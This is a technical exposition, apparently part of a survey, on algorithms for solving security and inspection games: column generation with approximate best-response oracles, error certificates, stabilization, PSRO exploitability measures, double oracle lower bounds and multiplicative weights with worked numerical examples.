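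A repeat proves the inequality in step 2, because no placement on the list has a negative reduced cost. Guo and colleagues' proof uses the repeat only for this inequality. The run may therefore stop with the same guarantee when a placement satisfies the inequality, even if that placement is not on the list.

In the six-target game, with {A, B} on the list, forward greedy returns {C, A}, whose loss of 1.32 is well above the restricted value of 0.6. Bahamondes and Dahan's rule stops the run there. Under the older rule, {C, A} joins the list, the solver finds the same mixture again, and the run continues until the oracle returns a set already on the list. If the oracle breaks the tie the other way and returns {C, B}, that set joins the list too.

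Bahamondes and Dahan suggest that their rule could make convergence much faster in practice. Dropping the repeat alone probably speeds up many runs only slightly. Adding a column with a reduced cost of zero or more leaves the current solution optimal, so a solver that restarts from that solution returns the same attack plan. A deterministic oracle then returns the same placement, which is now on the list, so the older rule takes only one extra round. It takes more when the attacker has several optimal plans and the solver moves between them, or when the oracle breaks ties at random.

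The tolerance may matter more. A rule that stops only when the oracle repeats a placement cannot include a tolerance. It keeps adding placements with a reduced cost of −0.0001 for as long as the oracle finds new ones, although the first of them already proved that the loss was within 0.0001 of the bound implied by the oracle's guarantee.

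## Best responses with no proven factor, and how to bound the error afterwards

A proven factor α bounds the defender's loss in advance, but the bound is often too loose to be useful, and many quick searches have no proven factor. The defender can still bound the error after the run, using the worst-case loss of the final mixture and a lower bound on the value $V$ of the game.

### A certificate that works for any oracle

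For any defender mixture and any attack plan $\rho$, $V$ lies between the best response's loss against $\rho$ and the mixture's worst-case loss. In the inspection game, that worst-case loss is the restricted value $\nu$. If $L$ is a proven lower bound on the best response's loss against $\rho$, then $L\le V\le\nu$, and the defender's mixture loses at most $\nu-L$ more than an equilibrium mixture would. This bound holds whether the placements on the list came from a greedy rule, a neural network or a dispatcher's habits.

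*Selected Topics in Column Generation* (Lübbecke and Desrosiers, 2005) gives a version of this bound for general linear programs. If $\bar z$ is the restricted value, $\bar c^*$ the lowest reduced cost and $\kappa$ an upper limit on the sum of the variables, the true optimum lies between $\bar z+\kappa\,\bar c^*$ and $\bar z$. The defender's variables are probabilities, so $\kappa=1$, and the lower end becomes $\nu+(U(S^*,\rho)-\nu)=U(S^*,\rho)$, the best response's loss. The paper shows that this bound equals the one from Lagrangian relaxation, which is why many papers call it the Lagrangian bound.

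In a game, the variables are probabilities that sum to 1, so $\kappa=1$. *Imperfect Is Perfect* (Liu and Yang, 2026) plans delivery routes for up to 1,000 customers, and its variables can sum to as much as the number of customers. With 1,000 customers, a lowest reduced cost of −0.01 leaves a gap of up to 10.

The loss of a placement found by a heuristic cannot serve as $L$, because a better placement may exist. *A Dual-Guided Column-Generation-Based Matheuristic for Integrated Railroad Blocking* (2026) notes for freight trains that exact pricing gives a valid lower bound, while heuristic pricing gives useful columns but no bound. Rounding errors can also invalidate a bound, so *A Numerically-safe Branch-Price-and-Cut Algorithm for the Length-Constrained Cycle Partition Problem* (2026) computes its bounds in exact integer arithmetic.

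### Where the lower bound comes from

If the oracle does have a proven factor α, the bound $L=U(\hat S,\rho)/\alpha$ takes no extra work to compute, but it can be very weak. In the triangle game with detectors that catch an attack with probability 0.9, the value is 0.4. Against an attacker who picks each side with probability 1/3, reverse greedy returns a corner with a loss of 0.4, which is optimal. But the curvature is 0.9, so α = 10 and $L$ is only 0.04.

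The proof of reverse greedy's factor gives a slightly better bound. If $U_{\text{all}}$ is the loss with detectors everywhere, then

$$L=U_{\text{all}}+(1-c)\,\big(U(\hat S,\rho)-U_{\text{all}}\big).$$

In the triangle this raises $L$ from 0.04 to 0.049. In the six-target example, where the best placement loses 0.6, it raises $L$ from 0.06 to 0.276.

An integer programming solver gives a lower bound that doesn't require an approximation factor. Branch and bound maintains this bound throughout, so the defender can stop the solver at any time and use the current bound as $L$. In the network of four locations and six pipes, the bound rose from 0 to 1/6, the value of the game, after a single branching. The bound never gets worse as the solver runs, so the defender can decide how long to run it for a tighter certificate.

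The defender can also solve the pricing problem to optimality once, after a run that used only quick searches. Then $L=U(S^*,\rho)$. If $L\ge\nu$, the mixture is an equilibrium strategy. Otherwise $S^*$ has a negative reduced cost, and the defender can accept the gap or add $S^*$ to the list and continue.

Even an exact best-response call gives a loose bound if the attack plan is poor. Suppose a quick search ends the run on the triangle with the list {A, B}. The restricted value is 0.55, and the attacker splits evenly between bc and ca. The best response is corner C, which monitors both sides and loses 0.1. The error bound is therefore 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45, though the defender's mixture is only 0.15 above the value of the game.

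### Keeping the best bound

The restricted value never rises during column generation, but the lower bound $L$ can go up and down. Each new column changes the attacker's plan, often drastically, and the new plan may be much easier to defend against. Every $L$ is a lower bound on the same $V$, so the defender can keep the largest one from any round.

In the triangle game, suppose the run starts by finding a best response to the uniform plan, as a way of choosing the first placement:

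| Attack plan | List | Restricted value | Best response's loss | Largest $L$ so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | none yet | none yet | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always bc | {A} | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| bc or ca, evenly | {A, B} | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the run stops at {A, B}, using the earlier bound of 0.4 reduces the certified error from 0.45 to 0.15. The loss is then provably at most 0.55/0.4 = 1.375 times the game's value, regardless of which oracle produced the columns.

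The defender should also store the attack plan that gave the largest $L$. This plan and the final mixture form an approximate equilibrium, in which the two players' possible gains from switching strategies add up to at most $\nu-L$.

### Quick search first, exact search when it fails

A certificate helps only if its gap is small. The usual way to close the gap is to run a quick search in most rounds and an exact one when the quick search finds no improving column. Gilmore and Gomory used this method for the cutting-stock problem, and SNARES used it to place checkpoints. *When Simpler Beats Learned* (2026) compares several quick searches within the same scheme for graph colouring. An exact solver takes over when the quick search finds nothing, and the run ends when both fail. If time runs out first, the algorithm falls back on a Lagrangian bound. Liu and Yang's routing solver tries two levels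 of heuristic search before an exact one. The heuristics handle most rounds, but only a complete exact search can prove that no useful route remains.

The exact solver rarely has to find the best placement. In *When Simpler Beats Learned* it stops at the first improving column. It can also use the restricted value $\nu$ as a cutoff and discard every branch whose lower bound is at least $\nu$. Only the last search has to run to the end. It discards every branch, which proves that no placement improves the mixture, and the certificate closes with $L=\nu$.

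Guo and colleagues tested the scheme, which they called CCG*, on their smuggling game. The greedy rule looks for a deployment, and the local search looks for a smuggling path. CCG* calls an exact nonlinear program when the greedy rule returns a deployment already on the list, or when the local search finds no path worth adding. They compared CCG* with the double oracle algorithm, the full linear program, and CCG, which runs the exact programs in every round.

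The random networks imitate highways, with towns scattered over a rectangle and each pair joined with a probability that falls exponentially with distance. Towns had 2.7, 2.86 or 3 roads on average, and 2.86 matches real road networks. There were 30% as many stations as towns and roads combined, and the defender could staff half the stations. A staffed station intercepted 40% to 60% of the goods passing it. The networks had 10 to 60 towns, and each result is an average over 40 networks. The experiments ran on a desktop computer with a 30-minute limit, and the linear program could use up to 8 GB of memory.

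The linear program and the double oracle algorithm both failed before reaching 60 towns. CCG did much better, and CCG* was much faster still. Both CCG and CCG* finish with exact programs, so the difference in speed between them comes from the quick searches.

Guo and colleagues also compared CCG*'s mixtures with three simple rules, which staff stations with probabilities that are equal, proportional to their interception rates, or proportional to the most goods each could intercept. The smuggler always replied with the best flow against the mixture in use. CCG*'s mixtures let the least through in every test, and the rule based on goods came second. CCG*'s mixtures still did best when the smuggler misjudged the deployment probabilities by up to 20%, and on the road networks of the Laredo and San Diego border sectors.

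These comparisons show that optimizing beats rules of thumb, but they do not measure the distance from $V$. That distance depends on the exact programs, and the program for paths maximizes a convex function, so a solver may miss a path. CCG* does not rely on the greedy rule's 63% guarantee, because it never stops on that rule's answer alone.

### Slow progress and stabilization

Column generation often progresses quickly at first, then adds many columns that barely change the value of the restricted game. *Learning to Control Stabilization in Column Generation* (2026) calls this the *tailing-off effect* and attributes it to unstable dual variables. In a security game, this instability means that the attacker's plan changes sharply from round to round, so the oracle keeps computing responses to plans that are soon replaced.

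*Smoothing* reduces the swings. Let $\rho_c$ be the attack plan with the best lower bound so far, $L_c$, and choose a weight $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The oracle then answers the blended plan

$$q=(1-\theta)\,\rho+\theta\,\rho_c.$$

If its placement $S$ has a negative reduced cost against the real plan $\rho$, it enters the list as usual. If not, the round has *mispriced*, but it still achieves something. Suppose $S$ is an exact best response to $q$. The loss is linear in the attack plan, so

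$$U(S,q)=(1-\theta)\,U(S,\rho)+\theta\,U(S,\rho_c)\;\ge\;(1-\theta)\,\nu+\theta L_c.$$

The left side is a new lower bound on $V$, and its distance from $\nu$ is at most $\theta(\nu-L_c)$. With $\theta=1/2$, every mispriced round at least halves the certified error. This argument fails with a heuristic oracle, because its placement may be far from the best response to $q$.

Liu and Yang's solver starts with a weight of 0.5 and adjusts it during the run. They add a neural network that predicts good starting prices, the counterpart of a good first attack plan. Unexpectedly, the worst initial list they tried contained all the columns of an optimal solution, and with it the solver did not finish on half of their hardest instances.

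This can happen in the square game, where the defender has one perfect detector to guard four sides. Placing it at the opposite corners A and C half the time each is optimal, so with the list {A, C} the restricted value is already 1/2, the value of the full game. But the solver may return an attack plan that doesn't prove this, such as one that hits ab or bc with equal probability. Corner B monitors both of those sides, so its loss against this plan is 0 and it enters the list, though it cannot improve the value.

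Liu and Yang address this by keeping a large and varied pool of ordinary routes outside the master problem. In each round, the solver checks the pool at the current prices and adds only the routes that would help. On 95 instances with 300 to 1,000 customers, this cut the time to reach the certified bound to 26% of the original. Adding the predicted starting prices and moving the exact search to a graphics processor cut it to 13%. A defender could reuse old patrol schedules the same way, since checking one takes a single evaluation of the loss.

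### Averaging dual solutions in the coalitional security game

*Coalitional Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2016) uses a different form of stabilization. It models terrorist groups that share weapons, money and training through a network of contacts. The defender can cut links, each at a cost. Groups that remain connected form a coalition, whose value is the total value of the targets it can attack with its members' pooled skills. The defender chooses one fixed set of links to cut, to minimize the coalitions' total value plus the cost of the cuts.

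The integer program has one column for every possible coalition, so Guo and colleagues use branch and price. The reduced cost of a coalition $C$ is

$$v(C)-\sum_{i\in C}f_i-\sum_{(i,j)\text{ inside }C}g_{ij},$$

where $v(C)$ is its value, $f_i$ the dual variable for group $i$ and $g_{ij}$ the one for the link between $i$ and $j$.

There are often many optimal dual solutions, and a solver usually returns an extreme one. Guo and colleagues instead optimize several random objectives over the set of optimal dual solutions and average the results, a method called *interior point stabilization*.

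The same idea works on the square game. With the list {A}, the attacker can always hit bc, always hit cd, or mix the two. If the solver returns bc alone, corners B and C look equally good, and B may enter without improving the defender's value. The average of the two extreme plans hits bc and cd half the time each, and only C monitors both, so C enters. With the list {A, C}, the attacker has four extreme plans, each pairing bc or cd with da or ab. Their average is the uniform plan, against which every corner loses 1/2, so the run stops after two rounds instead of as many as four.

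Pricing a coalition is also difficult because computing $v(C)$ means choosing the best attacks the coalition can carry out, which is NP-hard. Guo and colleagues allow fractions of attacks, which overstates a coalition's value by a factor of at most one plus the number of skills. The defender's total cost then stays within the same factor of the optimum. Their tests use 20 skills, so that factor is 21.

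A greedy search runs first. It starts from each group in turn, keeps adding the member that lowers the reduced cost most, and returns every coalition with a negative reduced cost, so each round can add many columns. The relaxed program runs only when the greedy search returns nothing.

On five kinds of random network, averaging the dual solutions and adding many columns at once sharply reduced the number of rounds. The version with the fallback gave almost optimal plans, far closer to optimal than a factor of 21. The greedy search alone was faster but gave worse plans, though they were close to optimal on large, well-connected networks. Guo and colleagues judge that both versions could handle a real network of 76 groups in the Middle East.

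### Policies trained by trial and error

A certificate requires a bound on the value of the best response, which is hard to obtain in games that unfold over time. In a game about defending a computer network, a pure strategy is a *policy*, a rule that chooses actions based on what the player has observed. Researchers often represent policies as neural networks and train them by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to increase the reward a policy earns.

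The policy-space response oracles (PSRO) method follows the double oracle algorithm but replaces the best-response oracle with reinforcement learning. *PoolFlip* (2025) credits the method to Lanctot and colleagues (2017). PSRO trains a new policy for each player against the opponent's current mixture, and simulates every pair of policies to estimate the payoffs. It stops when neither new policy improves on the current mixture.

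When a neural network is trained to find a best response, no theorem bounds how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, so the approximation factor α is unknown. With the opponent's mixture fixed, finding a best response is a decision problem for one player, but it usually has far too many situations to solve exactly. Training stops when the computing budget runs out, and the result depends on the network's design, the learning settings and chance. If a new policy does no better than the player's current mixture, the two players' mixtures may be an equilibrium, or training may have missed a better policy.

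Researchers estimate *exploitability*, the amount a player could gain by switching to a best response. One common method is to train a new opponent. For example, *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which studies a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, trains new agents against a frozen copy of the program and reports their average reward.

A gap estimated with trained responses is too small when those responses are not optimal. Suppose a trained attacker raises the loss to 0.5 against the defender's mixture, and a trained defender lowers it to 0.3 against the attacker's mixture. The measured gap is 0.2. If the best possible attacker would reach 0.9 and the best possible defender 0.1, the real gap is 0.8. A certificate needs an upper bound on the best attacker's result and a lower bound on the best defender's loss, but training gives a lower bound on the first and an upper bound on the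 second.

The difficulty of bounding the error comes more from the game than from the neural network. In the inspection game, the defender could certify the result even if a neural network proposed every placement, because the linear program covers all the attacker's options and branch and bound supplies $L$.

### How recent security experiments measured exploitability

Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, reduce the computation PSRO spends on simulations by simulating the pairs of policies that matter most to the equilibrium and predicting the other payoffs with a learned model. Because the games are not zero-sum, Lanier et al. define exploitability as the larger of the two players' possible gains from deviating, as a fraction of the payoff range.

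The first tests used artificial games with 21 strategies per player, small enough to measure exploitability exactly. After twelve rounds, with a budget of 5% of the payoffs per round, exploitability was 0.024 in one game, compared with 0.091 for the best competing method on the same budget. Simulating every payoff gave 0.036. In a version of Colonel Blotto, the three figures were 0.082, 0.222 and 0.045.

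On two cyber-attack simulators, Lanier and colleagues could measure exploitability only against a fixed pool of six or seven policies per player. Their method reached the lowest exploitability by this measure with the fewest simulations. A low value means no policy in the pool gains much, but a newly trained attacker might.

They also derive a certificate that needs only the simulated payoffs. It assumes that every unsimulated deviation earns the highest possible payoff, and adds a margin for noise. It also covers only the policies in the pool. With the noise level and four simulations per payoff used in the artificial games, the margin is nearly half the payoff range at 95% confidence. Cutting it to 0.05 would take about 400 simulations per payoff.

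Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, train policies for networks of up to 20,000 devices. A learned filter shortlists a few devices at each step, and the policy acts only on those. They prove that if the chosen action is always within $\varepsilon_Q$ of the best one in long-run value, the policy is within $\varepsilon_Q/(1-\gamma)$ of the best policy, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$ and an error of 0.01 per step, the bound allows a total loss of 1.

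That bound would serve as an additive error bound for the oracle if $\varepsilon_Q$ were known. The proof also assumes exact long-run values and covers only the error from leaving devices off the shortlist, not training error. The main result is a higher payoff than competing learning methods achieve, which does not bound how well a stronger opponent could do.

Earlier, *PoolFlip* applied PSRO to FlipIt, a game in which two players compete for control of a resource. It reported that its defenders coped with an extended set of evolving attackers, which is again a test against particular opponents. *CyGym* (2025) introduced one of the two simulators that Lanier and colleagues used. In it, a player can act on any subset of the devices at each step, so even a single action is hard to optimize. The training method improves an action one part at a time, guided by a neural network that estimates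 long-run value, so one approximate search runs inside another.

*GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025) computes the certificate $\nu-L$, the gap between the two players' best-response values, exactly on games small enough to write out in full. Its games include a poaching game built from the tracked movements of elephants in a national park in Cameroon, and an infrastructure protection game built from maps and census data for Manhattan's Chinatown. The double oracle algorithm usually converged faster on these games than on versions with random payoffs, and on random infrastructure games the gap often oscillated. Random games are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a run on a realistic game will finish. Adding time steps to the patrols soon makes the payoff matrix too large to compute, so the gap can't be measured exactly this way on larger games.

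## How long it takes, and two other algorithms that use the same oracle

Column generation always stops, but the only limit so far on its number of rounds is the number of placements, about $4.0\times10^{47}$ for 25 detectors on the French gas grid. Bahamondes and Dahan point out that it may need exponentially many columns even if the oracle is fast, so they also give a multiplicative weights algorithm that uses the same α-approximate oracle and finishes in polynomial time. The ellipsoid method, a classical algorithm for linear programs, can use that oracle too.

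### Why a fast oracle is not enough

Suppose the oracle is exact and the tolerance is $\varepsilon$. In round $k$ the attacker's plan is $\rho^{(k)}$, the restricted value is $\nu^{(k)}$ and the oracle returns $S^{(k)}$. If the run does not stop there, $U(S^{(k)},\rho^{(k)})<\nu^{(k)}-\varepsilon$. Now take any earlier round $i$. Its placement $S^{(i)}$ is on the list, so $U(S^{(i)},\rho^{(k)})\ge\nu^{(k)}$. It was also a best response to $\rho^{(i)}$, so $U(S^{(i)},\rho^{(i)})\le U(S^{(k)},\rho^{(i)})$. Together these inequalities give

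$$\sum_e\big(\rho^{(k)}_e-\rho^{(i)}_e\big)\big(u(S^{(i)},e)-u(S^{(k)},e)\big)>\varepsilon.$$

Escape probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the two attack plans must differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in total over all targets. Every new plan differs this much from every earlier one, and only finitely many plans that far apart fit in the space of possible plans.

In a space with 964 dimensions, with 20 attacks and $\varepsilon=0.964$, comparing volumes gives a limit of about $10^{1570}$ rounds, which is far worse than the limit from counting the placements. *Complexity of Stochastic Dual Dynamic Programming* (2019) uses the same kind of argument for the cutting-plane method, which is column generation seen from the attacker's side. According to that paper, the exponential dependence on the dimension does not seem improvable in general.

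Changing the algorithm does not help either, unless the game has structure to exploit. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, studied games where each player has $N$ strategies, all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and an algorithm can look up any payoff or get either player's exact best response in constant time. They proved that approximating the value to within 1/4 with reasonable reliability still takes time of order $\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors, and gave an algorithm that achieves this. Without the best-response oracles, the time is of order $N$. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) proves the same $\sqrt N$ limit for games whose only payoffs are 1 and −1.

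The oracles save a lot of computation, but not enough when each player has $10^{40}$ strategies, because $\sqrt N$ is still $10^{20}$. The inspection game avoids this limit because its attacker needs only one number per target.

### Games on which the double oracle algorithm is slow

The double oracle algorithm, which generates strategies for both players, usually converges within tens or hundreds of rounds, but Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm prove in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that it can take exponentially many rounds.

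Their main example is a number game. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to $2^k-1$, and the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is exactly one higher. In the only equilibrium, both players pick the highest number. Suppose the highest number on either list is 7. The best reply is 8, because it wins 2 points against a 7 and at least 1 against anything lower, while 9 or more wins only 1 point against everything. Each round therefore raises the highest number by at most one. If the players start from random numbers, both start in the lower half one time in four, and the highest number then has to climb through at least half of the range. With $k=50$, that takes more than $10^{14}$ rounds.

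The number game can be described with only about $k$ states, because the players can choose their numbers one binary digit at a time. After each digit, the game only has to track whether the numbers are still equal and, if not, whether they could still end up differing by exactly one. Ties never occur between best responses or between equilibria of the restricted game, so no tie-breaking rule can help. A tolerance doesn't help either, because until the end of the run both players can gain 2 points by switching.

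Zhang and Sandholm prove four more results, which differ in the kind of game and in their assumptions about the choices the algorithm leaves open. In a *tree-form* game, only one sequence of moves leads to each position. A worst-case choice makes the algorithm run as long as possible. Each game needs on the order of $2^k$ rounds.

| Game | Starting strategies | Ties between restricted equilibria | Ties between best responses | Slow even for approximate equilibria? |
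|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the opponent's $k$-digit string; zero-sum, observable | any | any | any | no |
| Number game; zero-sum, hidden moves | random | none arise | none arise | yes |
| Number game without the 2-point bonus; zero-sum, observable | random | none arise | worst case | yes |
| A game of staying one number ahead; tree-form, *not* zero-sum | worst case | worst case | any | for errors below about $1/k$ |
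| Matching pennies mixed with $k-1$ easy games; zero-sum, observable, tree-form | worst case | worst case | worst case | for errors below $2/k$ |

The algorithm is slow on the guessing game only because the equilibrium mixes over all $2^k$ strings. It still finds a pair of strategies within $\varepsilon$ of that game's equilibrium in about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. The other four games have an equilibrium with only one or two strategies per player, yet the algorithm takes exponentially long to find it.

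The tree-form zero-sum result depends on adding a best response that gains nothing. It no longer holds if the algorithm adds only strategies that gain at least some fixed amount, as column generation does when it requires a reduced cost below $-\varepsilon$. The algorithm is still slow on the number games under this rule. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether this rule guarantees a polynomial number of rounds in zero-sum tree-form games.

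None of these is an inspection game. In each, both players have about $2^k$ strategies, and the algorithm has to build a list for each player. In the inspection game only the defender needs a list, because one probability per target fully describes the attacker. The results rule out any general proof that the double oracle algorithm is fast, but they leave open how many columns the inspection game can require. The graph games in *Modelling Network Resilience* are a more relevant warning about column generation itself.

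The lower bounds apply only to the plain double oracle algorithm. Two variants for tree-form games, sequence-form and extensive-form double oracle, need only polynomially many rounds, but the rounds can take a lot of computation. *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) shows that the extensive-form variant halves its target error each time it reaches the target, so the work per stage quadruples and the total becomes exponential after many stages. The paper proposes two variants that keep the total work polynomial.

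Later papers have not found a general polynomial bound for the plain algorithm. *CAP-DO* (2026) uses machine learning to choose better starting lists, but its proven bound on the number of rounds is still the number of strategies missing from those lists. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that its method stops after finitely many rounds if the oracle is exact, but gives an explicit count only for particular games. That count can be as low as four when the equilibrium uses a single strategy.

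### Multiplicative weights, step by step

Column generation computes a new attack plan from scratch in every round, so the plan can jump from one part of the network to another. Multiplicative weights changes the plan gradually and never solves a linear program. Bahamondes and Dahan's version works as follows.

1. Spread the attacks evenly: set $\rho_e=r_A/m$ for each of the $m$ targets.
2. Ask the oracle for an α-approximate best response $S^{(t)}$ to the current plan $\rho^{(t)}$.
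3. Multiply each $\rho_e$ by $\exp\left(\eta\,u(S^{(t)},e)\right)$, where $\eta$ is a small positive step size. A target that $S^{(t)}$ leaves unmonitored grows by the full factor $e^\eta$, while one where an attack never escapes stays as it is.
4. If the result is no longer a valid set of marginal probabilities, replace it with the nearest valid one. Return to step 2.
5. After $\tau$ rounds, stop. The defender plays each placement as often as the oracle returned it, and the attacker plays the average of the plans $\rho^{(1)},\dots,\rho^{(\tau)}$.

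In the triangle game with perfect detectors, a step size of $\ln 2$ doubles the weight of whichever side the detector misses. Dividing by the total then makes the probabilities sum to 1 again:

| Round | Attack plan (ab, bc, ca) | Oracle's answer | Side that doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | A | bc |
| 2 | (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | B | ca |
| 3 | (1/5, 2/5, 2/5) | C | ab |
| 4 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | A | bc |

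After three rounds the defender has played each corner once, and this mixture is exactly the equilibrium. After four, the frequencies are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and an attack on bc succeeds half the time. The averages move in and out of equilibrium and settle only as the number of rounds grows. The attacker's average after three rounds is roughly (0.26, 0.41, 0.33), which guarantees 0.26 instead of the equilibrium's 1/3. A smaller step size would have kept the plans closer together.

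### Why the averages are close to equilibrium

Theorem 3 of Bahamondes and Dahan gives the same bounds against the value $V$ as their Theorem 2 does for column generation, $\alpha V+\varepsilon$ for the defender and $(V-\varepsilon)/\alpha$ for the attacker. This time there is also a limit on the number of rounds:

$$\tau\;\ge\;\frac{4\,r_A^2\,\ell}{\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{rounds are enough, where }\ \ell=\max\{\ln(m/r_A),\,1\}.$$

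The proof compares the attacker's changing plan with the best fixed plan in hindsight. Let $\hat\sigma^D$ be the defender's final mixture and $\rho$ the attack plan that does most damage against it. The distance from $\rho$ to another plan $\rho'$ is the *unnormalized relative entropy*

$$D(\rho\,\|\,\rho')=\sum_e\Big(\rho_e\ln\frac{\rho_e}{\rho'_e}+\rho'_e-\rho_e\Big),$$

which is zero if the plans are equal and positive otherwise. Step 3 of the algorithm shrinks the distance from $\rho$ to the current plan by at least

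$$\eta\,\big(U(S^{(t)},\rho)-U(S^{(t)},\rho^{(t)})\big)-\eta^2 r_A.$$

Whenever $\rho$ would have done clearly more damage than the current plan, the current plan therefore moves towards it. Step 4 never increases the distance. The distance starts at no more than $r_A\ell$ and cannot fall below zero, so the total shrinkage over the whole run is at most $r_A\ell$. Adding up the rounds and dividing by $\eta\tau$ gives

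$$U(\hat\sigma^D,\rho)-\frac1\tau\sum_t U(S^{(t)},\rho^{(t)})\;\le\;\frac{r_A\ell}{\eta\tau}+\eta\,r_A.$$

Increasing the step size shrinks the first error term and enlarges the second. The two are equal at $\eta=\sqrt{\ell/\tau}$, where their sum is $2r_A\sqrt{\ell/\tau}$. This sum is at most $\varepsilon$ after the stated number of rounds.

The oracle comes in at the end. In each round its placement loses at most α times as much as any other placement against the same plan. Averaging over the rounds turns the plans $\rho^{(t)}$ into their average $\hat\rho$, so

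$$U(\hat\sigma^D,\rho)-\varepsilon\;\le\;\frac1\tau\sum_t U(S^{(t)},\rho^{(t)})\;\le\;\alpha\min_S U(S,\hat\rho)\;\le\;\alpha V.$$

For the French grid, $m=964$ and $r_A=20$, so $\ell=\ln 48.2\approx3.88$. With $\varepsilon=0.964$, or about one undetected attack in twenty, the count is $4\times400\times3.88/0.93$, or about 6,700 rounds. Cutting the error to a tenth would take a hundred times as many, about 670,000. The formula does not depend on the number of placements or detector locations, and it depends on the number of targets only through a logarithm. The factor $r_A^2$ cancels if the allowed error is a fixed share of the attacker's budget. With an error of 5%, $r_A/\varepsilon=20$ whatever the budget is, and the count is $1600\,\ell$.

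Unlike in column generation, the final attack plan is not an exact best response to the defender's mixture, so the attacker could raise the loss by a factor of up to $\alpha+\varepsilon/U(\hat\sigma^D,\hat\rho)$ by switching plans.

Multiplicative weights is less sensitive than column generation to a single oracle failure. Column generation needs the oracle to meet its guarantee only in the last round, but a failure there can end the run too early. Although multiplicative weights needs the guarantee in every round, one terrible placement in 6,700 rounds adds at most 20/6,700, or 0.003 attacks, to the bound. The method therefore suits oracles that use random sampling.

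The proof is just as easy to adapt to an oracle with a different kind of guarantee, because the oracle appears only in the last chain of inequalities. With forward greedy, the bound is $aV+(1-a)r_A+\varepsilon$, as in column generation.

### Projecting the plan back

After the multiplication in step 3, some marginal probabilities may exceed 1, and their sum may exceed the attacker's budget. Step 4 finds the valid plan with the smallest relative entropy to the updated one. Bahamondes and Dahan prove that this plan has a simple form. Write $\tilde\rho$ for the updated plan. The projection multiplies every entry by the same factor $\mu$ and cuts off anything above 1:

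$$\rho^*_e=\min\{\mu\,\tilde\rho_e,\,1\}.$$

If the entries, capped at 1, sum to at most the budget $r_A$, then $\mu=1$. Otherwise $\mu$ is the factor at which the capped entries sum to exactly $r_A$. With a single attack, this means dividing by the sum, as in the triangle.

Suppose the attacker has two attacks and currently attacks four pipes with probabilities (1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The oracle's placement monitors only the third pipe, with a perfect detector, and the step size is again $\ln 2$. The other three entries double, giving (2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4). Scaling everything down to a total of 2 would leave the first entry at 1.11, which is too large to be a probability. Capping it at 1 leaves a total of 1 for the other three. They sum to 1.6, so they are multiplied by $\mu=1/1.6=0.625$, and the new plan is (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

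To find how many entries to cap, one can go through them from largest to smallest. For each entry, one scales the whole plan so that this entry equals 1, caps the larger ones at 1, and adds up the total. If the total is within the budget, the entry is capped. For the first pipe the total is $1+1.6/2=1.8$, which is within the budget of 2, and for the second it is $2+0.8/0.8=3$, which is not, so only the first entry is capped.

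Sorting $m$ entries takes time proportional to $m\log m$. Bahamondes and Dahan avoid sorting by using a search that starts at the median, which a standard selection method finds without a full sort. If the median belongs at the cap, so do all the larger entries, and the search continues among the smaller ones. Otherwise, it continues among the larger ones. Each step halves the remaining candidates, so the total work is proportional to $m+m/2+m/4+\dots$, which is less than $2m$.

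The result is neat, but it probably saves little time on a gas grid. Sorting 964 numbers is almost instant, while a round of forward greedy on the same grid evaluates about 20,000 placements.

The algorithm's more important advantage is that it works on marginal probabilities. A standard multiplicative weights algorithm keeps one weight per pure strategy, and the attacker on the French grid has about $1.6\times10^{41}$ pure strategies.

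### From learning theory to sensor placement

The method comes from the study of repeated games. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire showed in 1999 that if one player updates weights in this way and the other always plays a best response, the resulting strategies are within an additive $\varepsilon$ of the game's value. They assumed payoffs between 0 and 1, and the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of strategies, divided by $\varepsilon^2$.

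Andreas Krause, Alex Roper and Daniel Golovin introduced approximate best responses in 2011, according to Bahamondes and Dahan. In their game, the defender places sensors against a worst-case intrusion. The defender's payoff is submodular, so forward greedy achieves 63% of the best response's payoff, and the final mixture keeps this fraction, up to a small additive error. Yasushi Kawase and Hanna Sumita extended the result in 2019 from payoffs between 0 and 1 to any nonnegative payoffs.

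Krause and colleagues assumed that the attacker has only polynomially many strategies. That assumption fails when the attacker can make several attacks at once, so Bahamondes and Dahan had to move the weights to the marginals and add the projection. They also had to give up a constant approximation factor, because theirs depends on the curvature. In 2018, Bryan Wilder had already used continuous optimization to handle an attacker with exponentially many strategies, but he guaranteed only $(1-1/e)^2$, or about 40%, of the best payoff.

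Other algorithms combine weights with the growing lists of the double oracle algorithm. Online Double Oracle updates the weights only of the strategies found so far, and its error after $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{k\ln k/T}$, where $k$ is the length of the longer final list. This is good if the lists stay short, which is not guaranteed. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) gives each new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been on the list from the beginning. That weight depends on the strategy's total loss over all past rounds, which takes a single calculation because it equals the number of rounds times the strategy's loss against the opponent's average play. In tests on matrix games, poker and the card game Goofspiel, a version that also discounts old rounds often came much closer to equilibrium in the same number of rounds.

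### The ellipsoid method with an unreliable test

Column generation can take exponentially many rounds, and multiplicative weights leaves an error $\varepsilon$. *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky, 2018) describes a method that in theory avoids both problems.

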